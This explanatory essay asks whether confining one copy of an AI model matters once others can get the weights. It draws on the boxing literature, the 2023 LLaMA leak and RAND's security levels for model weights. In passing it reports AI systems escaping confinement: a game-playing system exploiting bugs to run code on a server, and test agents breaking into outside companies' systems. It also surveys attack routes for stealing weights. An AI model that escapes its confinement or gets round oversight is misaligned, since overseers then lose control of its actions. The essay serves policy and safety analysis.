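# Does confining one copy of an AI model matter when others can obtain the same model?

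## What does it mean to confine one copy of a model?

Confining an AI model means restricting what it can reach, receive and send while it runs. A developer might run the model on machines with no internet connection, give it one task at a time and let out only the answer. Since the early 1990s, researchers have debated such arrangements, under the names "boxing", "containment" and "confinement", as a way to get useful work from a powerful system without letting it act freely in the world. Most of them pictured one machine in one laboratory. But an AI model today is a file that people can copy. A thief can take it, an insider can leak it, or the developer can publish it. A rival with enough money can also train an equally capable model. People disagree about what a developer gains by confining its own copy if somebody else runs another one without restrictions.

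### Weights, copies and instances

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights determine how the model behaves afterwards, and the developer stores them as a file. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around 1 terabyte. A file of that size fits on a portable drive and takes a little more than two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second.

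Suppose a company owns such a file. The file does nothing until the company loads the weights into the memory of a group of chips and starts a process that takes in text and computes a reply. That process is an instance. One group of chips cannot serve every customer, so the company copies the file to a few hundred groups in several data centres and runs an instance on each. Every instance has the same underlying abilities because it uses the same weights, but the tools connected to each one differ. One instance may have a web browser and access to a customer's files, while another can only receive and send text. Shutting down one instance doesn't stop the others, and the company still has the file even if it shuts them all down.

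The phrase "one copy" is loose, and it was probably never literally true of any large model. Barnett points out that developers of frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) train them with many instances of the weights on different hardware and save many snapshots along the way. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, because a developer could destroy every copy it had and still be unable to prove that to a foreign government. In practice, "one copy" means whatever a single holder runs. A holder is any person, company or state that has a usable copy of the weights or an equal model, which is a separately made model that matches the original in the capabilities that made confinement seem necessary.

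Running a model also takes far fewer processors than training one. According to Barnett, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Someone who could never have trained the model can still use it once they have the file.

### What the restrictions apply to

Confinement applies to a running instance of the model. The operator decides which networks, files and programs the instance can reach, what data it receives, and who sees what it produces. These restrictions don't change the model's weights, so they don't carry over if someone copies the weights to another machine.

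The best-known design is the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They discuss additions such as slipping in questions whose answers the operators already know, to test whether the system is honest, and resetting it after each run so that it carries nothing over, although they see many ways around a reset.

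A stricter version of this keeps the system dormant between tasks. The process starts only when a human operator submits a task and stops once it returns an answer, so it has no long stretch of its own in which to pursue a plan.

Present-day language models are largely dormant by default. Such a model computes only while it processes an input, and in ordinary use its weights do not change. Developers end this dormancy by building software around the model: a loop that feeds each output back in as the next input, notes that persist between sessions, and tools that act on other computers. An operator who wants a dormant system can leave this software out, but the system then cannot do the long unattended work that many customers pay for.

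### Other copies in the early literature

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom want physical restrictions on every oracle, though they think such restrictions are never sufficient. They still expect an oracle to be safer than a system that acts freely, because keeping a machine contained and its answers accurate is a simpler problem than making an unrestricted machine safe. Their analysis concerns one machine and the people around it, and in their conclusion they do not discuss what happens when a second laboratory also builds an oracle.

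In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find some piece of helpful advice that led to freedom. This argument concerns a single prisoner. The essay's argument against bans on progress bears more directly on copies, although Vinge did not connect it to confinement. He thought every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, economic or military, that a law against it only ensures that somebody else will get there first.

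*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats boxing an AI as a security problem, mainly in the context of testing. It deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human at most mental tasks. Containment here means preventing such a system from tampering with its environment without authorization, and making sure that what the testers observe is real. The paper warns that the tests needed to show whether a system is safe to test may themselves be unsafe to run. It discusses copies that the system might make of itself on other computers, which a good container should prevent, but not copies made by a thief or equally capable systems that others have.

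In this work, competition from other developers is a reason to make containment less burdensome. Babcock and his co-authors sort measures by how much they burden a developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably slows the work, and heavy containment, such as allowing the system to answer only a handful of multiple-choice questions, severely reduces the system's usefulness. They judged the existing proposals too burdensome for competitive projects. A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that anyone who adopted heavy measures in a race would fall behind. They also conceded that containment is "not a long-term solution" but a tool for testing systems until developers can give them more robust properties, such as having learned what humans value, or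 not resisting when developers look for faults and fix them. Neither paper addresses how much a laboratory's containment helps once a competitor has the same system without containment.

Kaj Sotala comes closest to asking this question, in a series on the many separate paths to an AI disaster. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) observes that confinement presupposes that the builders want the system confined. If one cautious group contains its AI successfully, that "may be of limited benefit" when another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free. Sotala (2018) repeats the point in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*. In the usual story, developers want strict control and the machine works against them, but he adds cases where the creators release the system or even put it in charge of a major corporation.

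### Three ways for confinement to fail

Most of the literature is about an instance escaping, meaning that the running process gains access its operator meant to deny it, either through a software flaw or by persuading a person. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy give the example of a system trained to get high scores in Super Mario Brothers. It finds a bug in the game that raises its score, then a bug in the program that runs the game, and ends up executing code on a server, though its only aim is a higher score. Something similar happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

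Someone can also steal a copy of the model's weights while the instance stays confined. The instance goes on answering questions exactly as before, and an operator who inspects its confinement will correctly find it intact. Babcock and colleagues briefly mention this danger when they warn that a laboratory with a working prototype is likely to attract espionage. Better software walls around the instance don't prevent this, because the thief never goes through them. Preventing it requires security around storage, networks and staff.

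The holder may also choose to release the AI, and Sotala gives four possible motives. The first is profit. A company that lets an AI run its business may outcompete those that keep people in charge, and start-ups have less to lose from a malfunction than established firms. He notes that financial companies already trusted automated trading with enormous sums, even though a software glitch cost one of them, Knight Capital, $440 million in 2012. The makers may also come to think that confining the system wrongs it, or believe, correctly or not, that it is harmless. Finally, someone who is dying or losing a war might prefer a small chance of being saved by a dangerous machine to near-certain death.

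A single employee can also release the model against the holder's wishes, and Babcock and colleagues list deliberate release for ideological reasons among the human risks. An employer can guard against this by screening its staff and requiring two people for any change. But no technical safeguard helps when the holder itself decides to lift the restrictions, because the holder would have to maintain it.

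Sotala describes another case, in which the AI stays confined but people act on its every recommendation, until it is in effect making the decisions. This is a serious objection to oracle AIs, but it would apply equally if only one copy existed.

### Four routes to another holder

Other people can obtain a model through theft, a leak, open release or independent reproduction. These routes differ mostly in who ends up with the model.

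Theft usually gives the model to one new, capable holder, such as an intelligence service or a criminal group. The thief has good reason to hide the theft and not share the weights. The developer may not know about the theft, and a government that starts monitoring the developer may be too late because, as Barnett notes, someone could have taken the weights before the surveillance began.

A leak starts when someone with legitimate access passes the file on. This happened in 2023 to LLaMA, a language model that Meta had meant for approved researchers. The file may reach a few acquaintances or everyone with a download link. Barnett thinks authorities might still be able to stop the spread while only a few people have the file, though verifying that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

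In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then openly hold a copy, and companies can build products on it. This route spreads the model to the most holders in the shortest time. The decision to publish rests with whichever developer is most willing, which may not be the one that considered the model dangerous enough to confine.

Independent reproduction happens when another company or state trains an equal model from its own data on its own chips, perhaps with some help from the first model's published outputs. No file is transferred, so even perfect security around the original weights would not prevent it. At first only rich organisations can do this. But the computation needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 a year in the estimates that Barnett collects, and that range is so wide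 that it is unclear how fast the number of possible builders grows. Organisations that reproduce a model know how to make it as well as how to run it, so they can go on to improve it.

### The argument against confining a single copy

Put together, these points make an argument that confining one copy achieves little. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The danger lies in any running copy of the model, or any equal model, and not in one particular instance.
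2. Others will come to hold such a copy or such a model.
3. At least one of those holders will not confine it.
4. A free copy, meaning one whose holder does not confine it, can do what confinement stopped the first one from doing.

Therefore confining one copy buys delay at most.

The premise about where the danger lies rests partly on the fact that the same weights give the same abilities. It also requires the model to be dangerous at the scale the new holder can run it, since a holder with eight chips cannot run what a company with a hundred thousand can. The premise also depends on what counts as dangerous. Barnett includes models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify into either. Under that definition, a model that refuses harmful requests can still count as dangerous if its holder can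 train the refusals away.

The claim that others will hold the model is a prediction, and it is incomplete without a date. Any one of the four routes is enough to make it true, so a developer that wants to prevent this has to close all four, including the one through its competitors' laboratories. Whether some holder will leave the model unconfined depends on how many holders there are and who they are. It is more likely if a million people can download the model than if only three governments hold it under a treaty. Sotala's remark about the second group that frees its AI combines both premises in one sentence, that others will hold the model and that one of them will leave it unconfined. Vinge's remark about laws comes close to combining them.

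The last premise is as much about the world as about the model. What an unconfined copy can do depends on the chips, money and accomplices its holder can find, and on what defenders have done in the meantime. If a model could break into most computer systems in January, defenders may have repaired many of them by December.

"Delay at most" here means the time from the day the developer confines the model to the day the first unconfined copy can do the same harm. Its length depends on the fastest of the four routes and the least careful holder. The developer has some influence over theft and leaks, decides whether to publish the model, and has very little influence over when someone else trains an equally capable one.

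## What happened when LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023?

On 24 February 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced a family of language models called LLaMA and invited researchers to apply for the weights. One week later, on 3 March, somebody posted all the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and Meta could no longer control who had them. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, no major technology company had lost control of a proprietary model in this way before.

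### What Meta shared, and with whom

Few researchers could afford to train or run a large language model, and Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) said this held back work on known faults such as bias, toxic output and false information. Meta therefore offered researchers the weights themselves, while rivals such as OpenAI only let people query models on company servers. To "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta allowed only noncommercial research and decided on each application separately. People in academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories worldwide could apply.

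Meta chose who received the model, but this wasn't strictly confinement, because an approved researcher could run it on any machine and connect it to anything. Only the licence and good faith kept researchers from sharing the file.

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes models in four sizes, measured in billions of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Training the largest took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time. Renting one A100 then cost around $2 an hour, which gives a rough price for training each model. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing earns about 25%.

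| Model | A100-hours to train | Cost at $2 an hour | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82,432 | $165,000 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 135,168 | $270,000 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 530,432 | $1.1 million | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 1,022,362 | $2.0 million | 63.4% |

These prices cover only the final training runs. Touvron and colleagues estimate that they used the 2,048 chips for about five months in total, which would cost roughly $15 million at the same rate, excluding salaries.

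LLaMA was good for its time but not the best. Its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most benchmarks. On MMLU, its largest version trailed two unreleased Google and DeepMind models, PaLM (69.3%) and Chinchilla (67.5%). LLaMA was still well worth leaking because outsiders couldn't download those two, and Touvron and colleagues considered none of the models outsiders could download competitive with Chinchilla or even a smaller version of PaLM.

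### The torrent and the takedowns

Whoever posted the weights used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. No central server can be shut down to remove the file, so it stays available as long as a few people keep sharing it. On the same day, somebody proposed adding the torrent link to the official instructions on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A second proposal the next day pointed to copies on Hugging Face. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to the official version, compared it with the leaked one and found that they matched.

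The best account of the next few days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023). While downloading the torrent, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link to Meta's own server. Presser inferred that Meta had sent this link to an approved applicant, who then leaked the models and included the link by accident. Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge, but it switched off the link within two hours of Presser publishing it, which is consistent with his explanation.

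By then Presser had the files. At around two in the morning, he started copying them to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, which took 90 minutes. Anyone could then download all four models, 235 gigabytes in total, with a short script. The download took 98 minutes on his test machine. He assumed that thousands of people used the script.

Meta began sending takedown requests on 6 March. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, passed on Meta's complaint about "unauthorized distribution" and asked both sides to respond in public. Hugging Face removed the copies. On 20 March, an agent for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against Presser's repository. Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

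Presser's repository held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so GitHub could delete 403 copies of the script but not the torrent or the files on people's own disks. Copyright notices work on companies that host material for others and want to obey the law, but not on individuals who keep their own copies.

Presser had also considered whether he was doing harm. He wrote on the repository's page that the torrent "isn't going anywhere" and that determined people could get the models anyway, so his own opinion of the danger hardly mattered. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that one more available copy adds to what is already out there. Any one person can reasonably make this argument. But if everyone who mirrors the file makes it, a slow torrent known to a few enthusiasts becomes a fast download with a widely shared announcement, and nobody feels responsible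 for the wider access.

Meta's public response was mild. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that the company still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not end its open research practices. Outside Meta, Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would make companies less willing to share models with academics.

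### How cheap it was to run and change the models

Many people who downloaded LLaMA were disappointed at first. Meta had trained it to continue a text but not to hold a conversation, and the default settings in Meta's sample code tended to make the model repeat itself. Presser fixed the settings in an evening and judged the output close to GPT-3's.

Biderman expected hardware to be the main constraint, because most people didn't own machines that could run the largest version of LLaMA. Its 65 billion parameters normally take two bytes of memory each, or about 130 gigabytes in total, while the largest A100 chip holds 80. But users can save memory by rounding off each parameter, a technique called quantization, which makes the model only slightly worse. At one byte per parameter, the largest LLaMA fits on one A100. By 5 March a user was running it this way on a rented chip for $1.50 an hour,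 according to a comment that Presser copied onto his page.

On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that runs the models on an ordinary computer's processor. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the smallest LLaMA needs less than 4 gigabytes, which fits in a normal laptop's memory. Volunteers kept improving the program, and on 5 April Justine (2023) described a change that made it start faster. The post still told new users to request access from Meta, although the leak had made this largely unnecessary.

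Turning LLaMA into something like a chatbot cost very little. On 6 March, Presser had guessed that a clever research group would manage it within a year or so, but Stanford researchers published Alpaca on 13 March. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 to have one of its models write 52,000 examples of instructions and good answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. In the team's own blind comparison with the OpenAI model, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. At the end of March, a group from several American universities released Vicuna, a version of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They had trained it on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which they estimated cost around $300.

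Both comparisons with OpenAI's models were flattering to Alpaca and Vicuna. The Stanford students judged Alpaca's answers themselves, and the Vicuna group had GPT-4 judge Vicuna's and admitted that this wasn't rigorous. A short answer can look as good as ChatGPT's and still contain more mistakes. The costs matter more than the scores here, because anyone who has the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. At the rental prices above, training LLaMA-7B from scratch cost about $165,000, and turning it into Alpaca added less than $600.

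Alpaca and Vicuna also show that others can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. OpenAI kept its models on its own servers, but its customers still collected enough answers to train imitations. Training one model on another's outputs in this way is called distillation.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the leak. University researchers were the people Meta meant to approve, so Stanford could have built Alpaca without it. The leak mattered more for everybody else. The Vicuna group, for example, published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, to respect Meta's licence. People needed LLaMA's original weights to use them, and the leak let anyone get those.

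### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading members of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that Meta had released LLaMA with "seemingly minimal protections" and should have expected it to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had assessed the risk of a leak beforehand. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers, or letting them run the model only in a restricted environment that Meta provided. Either arrangement would have confined the model, so the leaker would have had no file to post.

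Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to open science. Later that month VentureBeat reported that Meta was preparing a version for commercial use. Meta released it on 18 July as Llama 2, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters and with versions trained for chat. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) set terms for using, copying, distributing and modifying the models. Businesses could build products on them, subject to a list of forbidden uses, and Meta no longer decided case by case who deserved access.

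There is little evidence that the leak forced Meta to release Llama 2 openly. Meta had talked about "democratizing access" from the first day, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. If Meta would have published Llama 2 on the same date anyway, the leak gave the public a model of this class about four and a half months early. Others were also working on a replacement. Touvron and colleagues had used only public data and listed their sources, and in April the company Together AI began rebuilding the dataset so that anyone could train on it. So even if every approved researcher had kept the file private, Meta's restrictions probably wouldn't have kept a comparable model from the public for long.

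### Did the predicted harms arrive?

After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also predicted spam, along with disinformation, and suggested that with some further training the model might help people write malware or build explosives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody knew everything these models could do, each widely distributed one was another chance for somebody to find a dangerous ability in it.

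Others doubted this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there didn't seem to be any documented cases. Presser said there had been similar warnings about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and that four years later no one cared about the model.

The senators were trying to make the case against Meta and had three months of events to draw on, but they cited no actual fraud or malware made with LLaMA. On spam and cybercrime, they wrote only that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting it. They reported that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do, and they mentioned people using it to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, whose public demonstration Stanford had taken down shortly after release, partly because it gave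 false answers. In the same letter, they cited reports of criminals using ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud, even though OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own servers and could ban people.

That comparison is too favourable to LLaMA, because ChatGPT had vastly more users and required no technical skill. OpenAI could also see what its customers typed, while Meta couldn't observe copies on other people's computers. Nobody can tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against a sudden wave of harm in the spring of 2023, but weak evidence about less visible harm.

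After July, it is almost impossible to determine how much the leak contributed to misuse, because a spammer could download Llama 2, which was free, better than the leaked model and already trained to follow instructions. Even a confirmed fraud with a Llama model in 2024 would be weak evidence of the leak's effect.

### What the case is evidence for

LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards. The largest version solved 10.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of school mathematics problems, and wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 23.7% of the short tasks in a standard coding test. Today's leading models solve nearly all the problems in both. So the absence of terrible consequences after the leak doesn't show that leaking a dangerous model would be harmless. Presser recognized this when he imagined critics asking whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear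 weapons in their basements, and replied, "No, but we're not there yet."

The case is much better evidence about how weights spread. One recipient was enough to release them, and Meta couldn't get them back even though it noticed quickly and had lawyers, cooperative hosting companies and control of the original link. The weights could have spread the same way if LLaMA had been dangerous.

People might behave differently with a model that frightened them, though. Hardly anyone who downloaded LLaMA had a reason to confine it, so their failure to do so is poor evidence of what they would do with such a model. Some of the volunteers who mirrored the files would presumably refuse to touch it, and the police would take more interest than they did in a copyright dispute. This would slow the spread, but stopping it would require deterring nearly everyone, since a few people are enough to keep sharing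 the file.

LLaMA's size also helped it spread, because hobbyists wanted a model they could run at home. A top open-weight model today is around a terabyte, about four times as large as the entire LLaMA package, and won't run on a laptop, so fewer hobbyists would want it.

The LLaMA leak doesn't show how hard it is to steal weights from a developer that never hands them out. Nobody needed to break into Meta's servers, because Meta was sending complete copies to people outside the company, and any of them could pass the file on.

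## How well are the weights of the leading models guarded?

Unlike Meta, which distributed the weights of LLaMA, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers and sell access to the running model. An outsider who wants the weights has to steal them. The companies' defences would probably stop most criminals, but probably not a capable state that makes a serious effort. Anthropic has reportedly admitted this weakness in its own defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for such judgments. It sorts attackers into five classes and sets a security level for each.

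### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at AI companies. They focused on the weights because a thief who has them can run the model with only some chips and knowledge of its general design, which the weights file itself may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model like GPT-4 costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Building an equivalent model from scratch would have required skilled researchers, a huge collection of text and computation that reportedly cost $78 million.

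The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same thing on everybody | Multifactor login; a record of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
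| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

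The same government can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. RAND's SL4 covers operations that an attacker can run more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that a leading state cares about most. So the level a company needs depends partly on how badly some government wants its model, and that can change as soon as the company announces a new ability.

RAND lists 38 attack methods in nine families. Attackers can run unauthorized code, use stolen logins, break access controls, or bypass them to reach a less protected copy. They can also get into a building, reach a network that is supposed to be isolated, compromise a supplier, or bribe or threaten staff. The last family is specific to AI and includes distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods against real targets.

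Stopping one family of attacks, however well, doesn't protect a company against the others. Perfect software security, for example, doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive. Eight of the attack methods are probably out of reach for anyone weaker than a leading state group, so a company can have very good security by commercial standards without having considered them.

State hacking programmes are also much larger than companies normally plan for. RAND cites a report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony by the FBI director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. RAND estimated the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but a government can make many.

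The lower levels are better supported than the higher ones, because the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

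### What it costs to go from SL3 to SL5

Suppose a researcher wants to find out why a model keeps making a mistake. The quickest way is to copy the weights to a machine she controls, install whatever free software helps, and examine them. At SL3 she must use an approved program that lets her run the model but makes it hard to copy the weights. Her access needs approval, possibly from more than one person, and somebody monitors what she does.

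At SL4 the company no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It has to build the critical restrictions into the hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres. Only approved programs may run, so useful new tools have to wait for a review. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than SL3 does.

At SL5 the researcher would work under supervision in a guarded room, on a network with no outside connection. Even authorized people couldn't carry large amounts of data out. If an important system failed, nobody could plug in an outside device to find the fault, because security would take priority over keeping the service running. The company would also have to make its own software and hardware or buy them from an extremely reliable source, a requirement that is hard to meet for firms that buy their chips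 from others.

Nobody seems to know how much these security measures would slow research. RAND's experts gave very different estimates of the costs, and the measures that interfere most with daily work were the most controversial. Some said a company can't secure its weights unless it limits access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can reduce the conflict between security and research, since a researcher who can run experiments through a restricted program doesn't need the weights file.

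Some of these measures would also confine the model itself. An isolated network with little outgoing traffic makes it harder for a thief to take the weights and for a running instance to send them out or reach other computers. But this isolation also makes it harder to sell the model to customers who expect an answer within seconds.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It didn't think anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected companies to need help from national security agencies. Some of the work could take years. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. The post also says security teams at AI companies are trying to raise their defences without slowing development,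 which rules out much of what RAND includes in SL5.

### Why the weights cannot stay in one room

A company could guard a single copy of its model's weights fairly well, but it has many copies and needs most of them. It saves snapshots during training so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of work, and it runs other copies to serve customers. Researchers want copies for experiments, and employees use the finished model in their own jobs. Sometimes another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

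RAND treats the places where a company keeps copies of its weights as separate environments, each of which needs protection. An old snapshot on a forgotten server is as useful to a thief as the best-defended copy, so RAND wants companies to gather the weights on a limited number of monitored systems as early as SL2. Even its plan for SL5 exempts copies in production use from complete network isolation, because a fully isolated model can't serve the public. RAND says companies need more research before they can meet SL5 while offering a model to customers.

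Confidential computing is probably the most promising remedy. It keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chip uses them, so even someone who operates the machine cannot simply read them out. This would help where a developer rents machines from another company, whose technicians have physical access to the hardware but are not permitted to see the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured the technology, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not ready for production.

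Restricting a model to selected customers doesn't necessarily reduce the number of copies. Anthropic offers its powerful Mythos 5 by invitation only and sells Fable 5 more widely. As rud.is (2026) points out, the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 only adds broader filters that block dangerous requests. A thief who took the weights from a server running Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because the filters are separate from the weights.

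Taking the file doesn't require much time either. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit per second.

| Connection speed | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

These times are why RAND includes limits on outgoing data among its measures. The text a model produces is tiny compared with its weights. A group of chips writing 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for customers, at about four bytes each, would need around 290 days to send out a terabyte. A company could therefore set the limit a little above normal use, and a thief copying the weights through that connection would need months, with a good chance of being noticed.

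A limit on traffic to customers doesn't cover the connections the company uses to move the weights itself. These must be fast, because when the company releases a new version, it wants the file on hundreds of groups of chips within hours. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limits on traffic. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to it. *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which Barnett cites, argues that compression weakens such limits further.

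### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the report. The Financial Times's own summary, which appears in finanzen.at's *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* (2026), lists both weights and "other sensitive research" as too weakly protected.

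Two unnamed people are thin evidence for a rating on a five-point scale, but named people have given similar estimates. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," according to Free Press Journal (2026). The companies don't publish their levels, but in an undated talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

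Neither company seems to have disputed the rating. In the replies that Protothema reports, Anthropic said defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and was a national security matter on which government and industry must cooperate. OpenAI said security was among its main priorities and it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal. It said that it was investing in better measures and that no leading developer had reached the required level of security. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months and says these reports cover its security controls as well as its models' properties.

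A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness in public, so this admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings. Its remark about the rest of the industry also shows why improvement is slow. If only one firm adopted SL5, it would slow down while its competitors carried on as before. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

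The August report also gives some idea of how quickly Anthropic would notice an intruder. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors at its data-labelling suppliers had gained access to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route had been open for several weeks, and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights or breached the core networks. The quick response is reassuring, but Anthropic needed an outsider to alert it to the problem.

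Anthropic was also slow to notice some of its own models' behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside firm's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* counts 141,006 test runs with unintended internet access, which Anthropic discovered only when it reviewed old records. rud.is notes that Anthropic's later review of activity still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters.

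None of these incidents involved stolen weights, and Anthropic's rivals may have had similar incidents without describing them. But a company that misses this much during routine work could plausibly fail to notice a careful spy.

### What a theft would change

In 2024, RAND knew of one case, "arguably two", in which one of the best models of its time had leaked and could not be taken back. The first was LLaMA, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. These leaks became known because the files appeared in public. A spy would keep the files private, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how often states steal models. RAND does cite older thefts from companies with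 large security budgets, including one in which hackers took source code from Microsoft.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal post by Banerjee, argues that money is a weak motive for stealing a model. A thief who sold public access to the model would be competing with its developer, which has more chips and lower costs. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but it would have little reason to if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

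A state has better reasons to want the model for its own use. It could train the model to stop refusing requests, then use it for surveillance or weapons work. It could also steal an unreleased model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee thinks this could help a country that is behind overtake the leader, if the stolen model is good enough at research. The weights alone reveal little about how the developer trained the model, but anyone able to steal them has probably stolen research secrets too.

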